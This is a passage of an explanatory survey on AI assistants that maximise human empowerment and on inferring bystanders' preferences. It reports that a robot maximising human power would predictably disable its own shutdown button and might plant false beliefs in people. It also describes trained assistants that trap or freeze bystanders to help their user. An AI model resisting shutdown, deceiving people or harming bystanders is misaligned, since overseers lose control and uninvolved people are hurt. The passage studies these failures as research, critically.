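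Suppose a student in a hallway can stay there, go to the bathroom, go into the kitchen, or walk through the kitchen to the pantry. If all four are equally likely, H(S), the uncertainty about where the student ends up, is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to pick out one of four places. The student's action determines the place, so H(S | A) is 0 and the student has 2 bits of empowerment. If a robot then parks in front of the kitchen door, the student can reach only the hallway and the bathroom, and has 1 bit.

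The second term matters when people don't control what happens to them. If a dense crowd carried the student to one of the four places at random, H(S) would still be 2 bits. But knowing the student's action wouldn't help us predict where they ended up, so their empowerment would be 0.

The result also depends on how often the person takes each action. Klyubin and his co-authors used the maximum over all possible frequencies, called the channel capacity. With the kitchen blocked, the student reaches the maximum of 1 bit by going to the bathroom half the time. If the student tries all four actions equally often, they end up in the hallway three times out of four, and the mutual information is 0.81 bits.

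Recent work often uses effective empowerment, the mutual information under the person's own policy. This can be a poor guide to their freedom. A student who always goes to the kitchen has zero effective empowerment even when every door is open, because their action never varies. An assistant usually doesn't know the person's policy, so Yang and colleagues calculate effective empowerment as if people moved at random.

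### Assistants that empower one person

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add the empowerment of the person being helped to the assistant's reward:

R = R_original + c · E(s_h)

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E(s_h) is the person's empowerment in their current state, and c is the weight given to that empowerment. In one illustration, a robot controls four doors. The person is too big to fit through one of them, and two others lead to the same place. Opening one of those two and the fourth door empowers the person as much as opening all four, so the robot has no reason to open the rest.

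Du and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and only the robot can move the blocks. The robot estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. They compared this robot with robots that tried to infer the person's goal. The table shows how often the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

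| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

A robot that inferred goals failed when it put a block on top of the person's real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no further evidence about the goal. The empowerment robot avoided this failure but took longer, because it cleared routes the person did not need.

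Counting outcomes doesn't work when positions vary continuously, so Du and colleagues also used a quick substitute, the variance of the positions a person might end up in. Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. Someone who can reach two points, five metres to the left and five to the right, has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 25. Someone who can reach five points one metre apart, from two metres left to two metres right, has 2.3 bits and a variance of 2. Noise that the person doesn't control can also raise the variance.

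Even so, the substitute helped real people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land an unstable spacecraft between two flags. Twenty participants played with a software copilot that could override their controls. They landed successfully in 17% of games with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one whose reward included the variance term. When the researchers set the weight c too high, the copilot kept the player's options open by hovering, which prevented the player from landing.

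To estimate someone's empowerment, an assistant needs to know what actions they have and needs a simulator to try them out. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn from watching alone. They measured choice in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the other agent can reach in n steps.
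- Entropic choice is the entropy of its state after n steps, so states it rarely reaches count for less.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of its next action, which is much quicker to calculate.

In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it up. A helper rewarded only for increasing the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected a leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the leader's amount of choice changes at every step, while the penalty for being caught is rare.

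In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and others proposed a way to estimate empowerment in larger environments. The method uses contrastive learning, according to Heitzig and Potham in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Roughly, a neural network learns to tell real sequences of events from mismatched ones. To do this well, it must learn which actions affect later states, and its internal representations can then be used instead of an explicit count.

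*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. A language model estimates how predictable the next stretch of a person's text is, and the assistant learns to supply the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. The assistant fills in boilerplate and stops where the person would have a real decision to make. Like most of the earlier experiments, this one involves only the person being helped.

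### When helping one person disempowers another

The helpers in the game of tag protected the leader by getting in the pursuers' way. That was the point of the game, but nothing in the helpers' reward would have stopped them from doing the same to a bystander.

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds, to find out how often this happens. Each gridworld contains an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching their own goal, sometimes after collecting a key, and they can stand on the goal square together, so both can succeed. Both follow a route planner. The assistant doesn't know either goal and learns to maximise one of four measures of the user's power: empowerment, Du and colleagues' variance, discrete choice or entropic choice.

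In one layout, the user starts in a corner, shut in by the assistant and a box. The assistant pushes the box into a narrow hallway and leaves it there, trapping the bystander. Stepping out of the way would have helped the user just as much. In another layout, the assistant can push boxes but not pull them. It helps the user less but harms the bystander about as much.

Yang and colleagues say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if

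J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(assistant) > 0

J_B is the total empowerment that the bystander can expect over an episode with a given assistant. The reference assistant acts at random.

They also prove a theorem about when this must happen. It concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's compared with something else the assistant could have done. Suppose the assistant chooses such actions more often than the reference assistant does, by a total of at least η, and each one costs the bystander at least δ. If everything else the assistant does differently benefits the bystander by at most ε, then the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever

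ηδ > ε

For example, if the assistant closes off a hallway ten more times than the random assistant does, and the bystander loses at least half a bit each time, the bystander loses at least 5 bits. The assistant would have to do at least 5 bits' worth of good elsewhere to make up for it. This calculation mostly just adds up gains and losses. It doesn't predict how often a trained assistant will choose such actions, which has to be measured in experiments.

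The first version of the paper, from November 2025, relied mainly on hand-designed layouts. The current version adds a test on 400 generated layouts in four conditions. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of cases, depending on the measure it was maximising.

These rates are not estimates for real offices or homes. The program that generates the layouts always traps the user behind boxes, so that the assistant has something to do. But it makes sure the bystander can reach their goal, and it tries to keep the remaining boxes off their shortest path. Yang and colleagues also say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. In a large open room, the assistant could put the box almost anywhere without trapping anyone.

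### Freezing the bystander

In one condition, the assistant can freeze the bystander for four steps. In the example layout, it did this increasingly often during training, although its reward depended only on the user's empowerment. This is probably because people in these grids can't walk through each other. A moving bystander sometimes blocks the user and makes it harder to predict where the user's actions will lead, and both effects lower the mutual information.

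The assistant would probably have a stronger incentive to freeze the bystander if it could better predict what the bystander was going to do. It estimates the user's empowerment by simulating the next three steps with everyone else moving at random. A random walker tends to stay near its starting square, and with four directions to choose from, it has only a 1 in 64 chance of following any particular three-step route. In most simulations, a bystander a few squares away never gets in the user's way, so freezing them gains the user almost nothing. If the simulated bystander walked straight towards a goal on the far side of the user, the two would meet more often, and the assistant would gain more by freezing the bystander.

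Oddly, the assistant's ignorance protects the bystander, but only partly. The assistant trains with a bystander who does walk towards a goal, so it can learn from experience that freezing the bystander early leads to states in which the user has more power.

### Compared with what?

The random reference assistant raises the same problem as the baselines in earlier sections. An assistant that moves boxes at random may block a hallway. Suppose it reduces the bystander's empowerment by 3 bits over an episode compared with having no assistant, and the trained assistant reduces it by 2. By the definition, the trained assistant has not disempowered anyone, although the bystander would have been better off without it.

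The opposite error is also possible. If the random assistant happens to move boxes that blocked a path from the start, a trained assistant that leaves them in place will count as disempowering the bystander. An assistant that does nothing would be a more natural comparison, because the bystander never asked for a robot.

### Adding the bystander's empowerment

The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this objective on 110 versions of the hallway layout, with the keys and goals in different places. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box into the hallway.

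With the joint objective, the assistant learned to increase the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's reward fell compared with the assistant that served only the user. In one of these layouts, which was also tested with a random assistant, both people still did better with the joint objective than with the random assistant.

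Moving the goals made little difference, which is not very surprising because the assistant never sees them and all 110 layouts have the same walls, boxes and starting positions. The result is therefore closer to a thorough test of one floor plan than to 110 separate tests.

Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that gives up some of the user's reward to preserve a bystander's agency may be better aligned with broader social values, but they leave the question open. Giving everyone equal weight in the sum becomes hard to defend as the number of bystanders grows. In an office of thirty, the manager who bought the scheduling assistant would get one-thirtieth of the weight. Designers could give the manager a larger caring coefficient, but they would have to choose its value, as in the kitchen example.

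Maximising a plain sum can also mean sacrificing someone. If blocking the hallway takes away the bystander's only choice, worth 1 bit, and gives the user 1.5 bits, blocking it raises the joint objective.

### Counting the goals that people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that is meant to prevent such trades. They also object to channel capacity itself, because it doesn't measure whether people can attain goals and assumes that they make perfect use of their options. Their measure of one person's power is

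I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over every goal g the person might have. C(g) is the probability that they would reach g, reduced for delay. The exponent ζ is above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who is sure to reach whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment.

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals a person can reach reliably. A person who can reach either of two goals with certainty has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit, while someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

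To calculate C(g), the agent needs a model of what the person would do if they had goal g, but it doesn't have to guess which goal they have. The model can allow for the person's mistakes. Suppose a person picks the right item from a menu of k with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably they choose. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, a menu of six gives them 1.09 bits and a menu of twenty only 0.65, because they pick the wrong item more often from the longer menu. An agent that maximised channel capacity would keep adding items despite these mistakes.

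For a group, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual values as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, with ξ above 0, and people with little power dominate it. If two people have 1 bit of power each and ξ = 1, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, and no gain in the other's power can bring the total back down to 1. The agent therefore never takes away one person's last choice to benefit the other.

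But this protection weakens as the number of people grows. With three people, the sum starts at 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise above 2 bits each, the sum falls below 1.5 and the agent prefers the new arrangement. In general, a person's last bit is protected against gains to k others, each starting with 1 bit, only if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. To protect one student's last bit against gains to thirty-one others, the designer would have to set ξ to at least 5.

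This measure avoids one difficulty with adding utilities. C(g) is a discounted probability between 0 and 1, so nobody's value can dominate just because it is on a larger scale. But the measure assumes that any goal of one person matters as much as any goal of another, which is a normative choice even though it looks like a technical one.

There is little evidence so far. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The grid had only one person, so the experiment couldn't test how the robot would divide power between people. The 2026 paper is theoretical.

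Heitzig and Potham's analysis also predicts some behaviour that people may not want. A robot that helps people a lot would usually disable a button that destroys it, since permanently losing the robot would reduce people's power. The robot might also give people false beliefs about each other if that would help them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. This defence is weak because the dispute is partly about whether the formula measures the right thing.

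### What a count of options leaves out

Suppose a student can bake, make tea, make a salad or use the microwave, and so has 2 bits of power. The robot then blocks the oven and unlocks the balcony. The student still has four options, and so 2 bits of power, but can no longer bake, which is what they came to do. Heitzig and Potham's measure has this property by design. Their neutrality axiom says that only the distribution of the C(g) values matters, not which goals the values belong to.

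Franzmeyer and colleagues found a case where the problem led to active harm. In one of their grids, the leader's apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. The leader can reach few other squares from inside the corridor, so its measured choice is low there. When the helper looked only a few steps ahead but weighted later rewards heavily, it stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. With a longer look-ahead, it stayed out of the way. The method from *AvE* was less predictable. It left the path clear when it looked one step ahead but blocked it at three and twelve steps.

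A longer look-ahead helped because the leader could enter the corridor, take the apple and come out again within the period the helper considered. It would not help someone who wanted to stay in the dead end, such as a student reading in a quiet corner, who can reach few places from there but may be where they want to be.

The case for counting options rests on averages. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a theorem by Alex Turner and others showing that, in environments with certain symmetries, most possible reward functions make it optimal to move towards a larger set of future states. A randomly chosen bystander therefore probably benefits from having more options. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a benefit to any particular person, and the goals of the bystanders a robot meets are far from random.

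The count also depends on how finely the designer describes the world. If the robot locks the pantry but gives the student a dial with 1,000 settings, the student gains almost 10 bits if each setting counts as a separate state. Heitzig and Potham warn that poor choices about the level of detail or the set of goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models. They call for independent attempts to break their method.

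Other harms don't reduce the count at all. A pedestrian splashed by a self-driving car can still go wherever they were going. In Disempower-Grid, the estimate of empowerment depends only on where a person ends up, so it doesn't fall for the student with a peanut allergy when the robot contaminates the kitchen, because they can still walk into it. Heitzig and Potham's measure would register the loss if its model of the student included the allergy.

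Measuring a bystander's power requires knowing what they can do. Yang and colleagues note the same difficulty with their joint objective, which requires every bystander's set of actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues' choice measures can be learned from observed behaviour, but behaviour doesn't always show how much choice someone has. Immediate choice is the entropy of someone's next action, so it is close to zero for a student walking purposefully to the oven and high for one who can't decide what to do. An agent that maximised it would have some reason to prefer the second student's situation.

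*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, defines power differently, by whether people act in line with their own values. An assistant can therefore disempower a user without reducing what the user is able to do. The study considers users, not bystanders, but the same distinction applies to the student whose oven became a balcony.

As a compromise, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the agent weight each goal by the probability that the person has it and update those weights as it learns more. If the student were 90% likely to want to bake, blocking the oven would cause a large loss, and the balcony would hardly make up for it. But the agent would need evidence about what the student wants, which counting options was supposed to make unnecessary.

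## Can the agent infer what bystanders want?

To act on a probability such as "this student is 90% likely to want to bake", a robot must first estimate it. The robot could watch what the student does, look at how people have arranged the kitchen, imagine itself in the student's place, or ask. Researchers developed most of these methods to learn about the user or an expert demonstrator, and some of the methods' assumptions fit bystanders badly.

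### Watching what people do

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm observes how someone acts and looks for a reward function that would explain their actions. This requires a behavioural model, a rule that gives the policy a person with a given reward function would follow.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common models. Under optimality, people always take a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, they make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer:

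P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the value the person can attain after taking action a in state s, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β again measures how reliably the person chooses the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high β they almost always choose the best action. The third model, maximal causal entropy, describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

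Suppose a student walks into the kitchen and can go to the oven or the kettle. The robot thinks it equally likely that the student wants to bake (the oven is worth 1 and the kettle 0) or wants tea (the reverse). With β = 2, a student who wants to bake goes to the oven with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88, and one who wants tea does so with probability 0.12. If the student goes to the oven, Bayes' rule gives

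P(bake | oven) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

A second trip to the oven raises this to 0.98. If the robot assumes people choose less reliably, with β = 0.5, the first trip raises it only to 0.62.

The calculation goes wrong if the robot is mistaken about the student's options. Suppose the robot is blocking the oven and the student makes tea. The student couldn't get to the oven and would have gone to the kettle whatever they wanted, so the trip is no evidence of their preference. But if the robot believes the oven is accessible, it will become 88% sure that the student wanted tea, and will then see less reason to move.

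### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Observing bystanders more doesn't always reveal what they want, because several reward functions can lead to the same policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is to be expected, since people can do the same thing for different reasons.

If a student always takes the best action, the robot learns which action is best but very little about how good the others are. Suppose two students bake every evening, but one would enjoy tea nearly as much and the other wouldn't enjoy it at all. If the robot breaks the oven, the first student loses little of the evening's enjoyment and the second loses all of it, but the robot could not have told them apart beforehand.

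A student who makes Boltzmann-style mistakes reveals more, because the mistakes show how close the alternatives are. If the robot has the right behavioural model and unlimited data, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, state that only two kinds of ambiguity remain. One is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The other, S′-redistribution, shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Neither changes how the reward function ranks policies, so neither matters to a robot that only wants to predict or imitate the student.

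But potential shaping does matter when a robot estimates harm, because harm is a difference between the values of two states, and shaping changes the value of each state from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s). In the example at the start, the kitchen was worth −10 to a student when the bowls were nearby and −13 when the robot had left them in a far cupboard. Another student might enjoy rummaging, gaining three points for taking bowls out of the far cupboard and losing three for putting them in. If we ignore discounting, the two students behave identically, because both have to take the bowls out to make their salad. But both kitchens are worth −10 to the second student, so the robot did that student no harm by moving the bowls.

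The robot could tell them apart if it saw them choose between the two kitchens, but bystanders seldom get to choose what a robot leaves behind. Designers can also remove the ambiguity by assuming that everyone loses one point per step and cares about nothing else on the way to their goal. The estimate of harm then depends at least as much on that assumption as on the student's behavior.

### Preferences or mistakes?

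So far we have assumed that the robot knows how people turn their preferences into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) drops this assumption. It treats a person's policy as the result of a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure, good or bad, that the person uses to pursue the reward. It proves that observing the policy can never show which planner and reward produced it.

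The Boltzmann formula shows why, since it depends only on β multiplied by Q, and changing the sign of both makes no difference. A student with β = 2 who values the oven at 1 and the kettle at 0 goes to the oven 88% of the time. So does a student with β = −2 who values the oven at 0 and the kettle at 1. This second student wants tea but usually makes the wrong choice. A third student might have no preferences and go to the oven out of habit. Mindermann and Armstrong add that watching the person in more environments does not solve the problem.

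Their other result is that a reasonable preference for simplicity, or Occam's razor, can't separate the true explanation from others that would lead the robot to do much worse by the person's real preferences. The robot therefore can't dismiss the student who reliably fails to get tea as a contrived explanation. Adding two minus signs turns one explanation into the other, which hardly makes it more complicated. A true account of a real person would also have to include a long list of biases, whereas "this person always does exactly what they want" needs no list, so a preference for simplicity may well favour the wrong answer.

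A preference for simplicity may not be enough to infer what people want. It seems to serve physicists well when they divide what they observe into laws and initial conditions, which could also be done in many ways. But a physicist who only needs predictions can accept any division that gives the right ones. A robot that has the student's preferences reversed also predicts the student perfectly, but it would take away the oven because it acts on the reversed preferences. The simplest way to predict people may also not involve a reward function at all.

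Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the designer has to add simple normative assumptions, which nobody can derive from observation alone. Few designers would hesitate to assume that "people usually get closer to what they want", which rules out a negative β. More ordinary cases are harder, such as a student who eats cookies every night. The student may love cookies or may be failing to resist them, and a helpful robot would behave differently in each case.

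*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) deals with such cases by specifying in advance the kinds of mistakes people can make. Its algorithm infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their movements around a small gridworld. Its explanations were similar to those of human judges who saw the same data, and both attributed odd choices to false beliefs or strong temptation instead of random error. A few actions often fit several sets of preferences, so the algorithm assigned each explanation a probability. A robot could use the result as its list of possible value functions for a bystander. However, the agreement with human judges only shows that the algorithm's inferences are roughly like human ones, which are sometimes wrong.

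### How accurate must the model of choice be?

No behavioural model will describe real people exactly, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2023) count the inferred reward as close enough if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, on a stricter test, if it ranks all policies in the same order. In 2024 they replaced these yes-or-no tests with STARC, a measure of the distance between two rewards.

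To calculate it, take all the reward functions that differ from R only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, pick the one with the smallest sum of squares, and rescale it to length 1. Call the result s(R). Then

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ · ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites. Two functions at right angles are about 0.71 apart. Apart from some technical conditions, a behavioural model is ε-robust to an error if the inferred reward is within ε of the true one, whatever the true one is.

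For the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, Skalse and Abate prove that this holds only if the person's actual behaviour always matches what the model would predict for some reward within ε of the true one. That condition is exact but hard to apply, so they also analyse several specific errors.

| What the robot gets wrong | What the theorems guarantee |
|---|---|
| How reliably people choose (β in the Boltzmann model, or the weight on unpredictability in the causal-entropy model) | The right ranking of all policies (distance 0) |
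| The pattern of mistakes, if the robot uses the Boltzmann model and people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | The right optimal policies, but not the right ranking of the others |
| Any aspect of behaviour, if the robot assumes optimality | Neither the right optimal policies nor the right ranking |
| The discount factor, by any amount | No distance below 0.5 |
| The probabilities of moving between states, by any amount | No distance below 0.5 |
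| The observed policy, by any amount | No distance below 1 |

The result in the table's first row is more useful for predicting people's choices than for estimating harm to them. Suppose a student chooses the oven over the kettle 88% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 2 infers that the oven is worth one point more to the student, and a robot that assumes β = 0.5 infers four points more. Both correctly infer that the student prefers the oven. But if each robot would have to give up two points to keep the oven free, and weighs the student's losses equally with its own, only the robot that assumes β = 0.5 will do it.

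The guarantee about patterns of mistakes has a similar gap. A student might take the best action 60% of the time and choose at random otherwise. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still infer what the student most wants. But it may be wrong about the student's second choice, which determines the harm once the first choice is gone.

An agent that assumes the wrong discount factor can misjudge what a bystander wants, even in simple cases. Suppose a student can have a snack now or a meal in ten steps, and the meal is worth 2.5 snacks. If the student's discount factor γ is 0.9, the delayed meal is worth only 0.87 snacks to them now, so they take the snack. A robot that assumes γ = 0.99 infers that the meal is worth less than about 1.1 snacks, since otherwise the student would have waited. It will therefore underestimate the harm of spoiling the meal.

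In this example, the error shrinks as the robot's γ approaches the student's. In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected this to be true in general, and wrote that the results would "presumably" be similar if the two discount factors were. A year later they proved that there is no such guarantee. The reason is that potential shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged only if it uses the right γ. If the robot uses γ₁ and the right value is γ₂, an extra reward of

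(γ₁ − γ₂) · Φ(s′)

is left over at each step. Φ can be as large as we like. If the two discount factors differ by only 0.001 and Φ is 10,000 in some state, the robot's inferred reward for entering that state is off by 10 points. The same thing happens with the probabilities of moving between states. Adding 1,000 points when an oven door opens and subtracting 1,000 when it sticks makes no difference on average if each happens half the time. If the true chance of opening is 51%, it adds 20 points.

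These theorems cover all three standard models and nearly any other model that is unaffected by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. But they are worst-case results, showing that some rewards lead to large errors. The rewards in these examples contain huge terms that almost cancel out, which seems unlike a student's preferences about an oven. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, provided the true reward is among those that remain.

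Small errors in the observed policy also matter less than the result about them suggests. With β = 2, a student who values the oven 0.01 points above the kettle chooses it 50.5% of the time, and one with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5% of the time. Misjudging the frequency by one percentage point can therefore make the robot infer the opposite preference. The distance is then 1, because STARC rescales both rewards to the same length, but the student loses only 0.01 points if the robot breaks the wrong appliance. The mistake would be serious only if β were actually much lower, because the same frequencies could then come from someone who cares a lot but chooses almost at random.

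Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who built several models from behavioural psychology into IRL. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously, examining what it has learned, and combining it with other sources of data.

### Reading a room that people have already arranged

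A robot can learn something about people's preferences before it has seen anyone act. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a room where people have been living already reflects what they want. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

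Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), asks how likely Alice would have been to leave the room in its present state s₀ if she had a certain reward function:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

θ is a list of weights on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases, and the sum runs over every possible history τ that ends in s₀. The algorithm assumes that Alice follows the causal-entropy model. It searches for the weights that best explain the room, allowing for a prior, and adds the resulting reward to the task reward.

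Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase breaks it on one crossing in three. The vase would then survive ten crossings only 1.7% of the time. If Alice would always avoid a vase she cared about, and the robot started with even odds that she cares, then finding the vase intact after her ten crossings should make it 98% sure that she does. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) interprets the state of the room more directly, as a choice Alice made from all the possible states.

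Shah and colleagues compared RLSP in gridworlds with a method that used only the task reward, one that penalised any change in the features, and relative reachability.

| Environment | Task reward only | Penalise change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no task reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
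| Train needs a battery, task mentions the train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, task doesn't mention it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that penalised change immediately broke the toy train to keep the train's position the same. RLSP inferred that Alice had not been trying to keep the train in any particular place. In the battery environment, RLSP inferred from the running train and the missing battery that Alice wanted the train to keep running. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, since that explained the missing battery almost as well.

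RLSP failed in the last environment because Alice's route never went near the vase. The vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from it and walked through it. When Shah and colleagues didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it also considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and it left the vase alone.

The robot also needs to know roughly how long Alice has been acting. If it thinks she has taken only one or two steps, it learns little. If it overestimates the time, it still learns what to avoid, but it gets worse at working out which tasks to do. For example, it may take two apples in a basket after 100 steps as a sign that she isn't very interested in apples.

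RLSP evaluates every possible history, which is feasible only in very small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduces Deep RLSP, which instead uses neural networks to simulate backwards from the present state. It then simulates forwards from that earlier state, using the policy that its current estimate of the reward would produce. If the backward histories contain an intact vase and the forward ones contain a broken vase, it raises the reward for intact vases. It repeats this until the two kinds of history match.

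Given ten snapshots of a running "cheetah" in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, Deep RLSP learned to run with a score of 6,917, compared with 13,236 for the policy that produced the snapshots. It also learned a fair imitation of balancing on one leg from a single snapshot. A much simpler method, which rewarded the cheetah for resembling the average snapshot, did nearly as well at running forwards and considerably better at running backwards, but it failed completely at balancing a pendulum.

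Deep RLSP succeeded in every gridworld from the 2019 paper where the original RLSP had, using features supplied by hand. The MuJoCo tests evaluated how well it reproduced skills and did not measure side effects.

### People who could not arrange the room

Alice, the robot's user, could go anywhere in the house, but many bystanders can't. If nothing a person did could have affected the state of the room, p(s₀ | θ) is the same for every θ, and the room contains no evidence about what they want. The vase that Alice never went near is a milder case, since its state gives little evidence about whether she cares about it. A robot that knew who had access to what would keep its prior about a person who couldn't have affected the room, which would at least reflect the lack of evidence.

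RLSP doesn't make this distinction, because it treats the state of the whole room as one person's doing. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that in any realistic setting many people shape the environment at once, and that their model ignores the constraints people place on each other. In the shared kitchen, the salt may be on the top shelf because tall students put it there, and the counter may have traces of peanut because the student with the allergy has never been able to cook there. A robot that assumes everyone chose the kitchen's current state will conclude that people want the salt on the top shelf and don't mind peanuts.

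When an agent wrongly treats the status quo as evidence of consent, the error favours the people who already had the most control over the kitchen. It does no damage if the existing arrangement happens to suit everyone else, as it might with an intact vase, but the method is least reliable for the people the status quo has shut out.

Even people with full access may not have arranged things as they wanted. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy only because he has been too busy to clean it. Shah and colleagues point out that people need the oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of human action, so RLSP would not infer that anyone wants it there.

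Shah and colleagues suggest modelling the environment as the work of several people who have different tasks but share preferences such as not breaking vases. If the robot had a record of who can reach which shelf, it could treat the position of the salt as evidence only about what tall students want. It would then know that it still had no evidence about what short students want.

### Imagining a swap

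*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a method that needs no evidence about the other agent's past. The robot estimates how good its own situation would be if it changed places with the other agent.

The robot trains two neural networks. One learns the ordinary value of each action to the robot, Q. The other chooses the robot's actions, and after each step it trains towards the target

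w · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a)] + (1 − w) · γ · max Q(s*, a)

where r is the robot's reward, s′ is the new state, and s* is the same state with the robot and the other agent swapped. The maximum in each case is over the actions a. The weight w is the robot's selfishness. At w = 1 it is an ordinary learning agent, and at w = 0 it considers only the other agent's prospects, as it imagines them.

In one gridworld, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. When they collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The robot earns a point for each step it survives, up to 500. A selfish robot harmed the cat more often, which also made it easier to survive, because the cat was the only danger. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. They could do this because they had been harmed in the same way and had learned from it how to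 value those positions.

In the other gridworld, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. Each gets 1 point for their first battery, 0.9 for their second, and so on. An agent that takes all nine gets 5.4 points, while a split of five and four gives the two a total of 7.4. Less selfish robots left more batteries for the human. The division was most equal at w = 0.5, and at w = 0.25 the robot ended up with less than the human. The human moved at random, but the robot estimated the human's prospects as though the human would collect batteries as skilfully as it could.

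Both experiments assume that the other agent's rewards are the same as the robot's. This assumption is reasonable for falls and collisions, which are bad for most things with bodies, but not for many other rewards. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot rewarded for plugging itself into the wall, which a cat would not enjoy. The experiments also gave the robot a ready-made way to construct the swapped state, even when the cat was out of sight, and the robot considered only one other agent at a time.

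Bussmann and colleagues suggest projecting only the robot's negative rewards onto others, on the principle of not doing to others what you wouldn't want done to yourself. That would stop the robot from plugging in the cat, but it wouldn't reveal harms that the robot can't suffer, such as an allergic reaction. For those, they propose combining the method with IRL or letting the other agent signal when it has been badly harmed. Because that signal would come after the harm, it could help the robot avoid contaminating the kitchen again but couldn't prevent the first contamination.

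### Asking first

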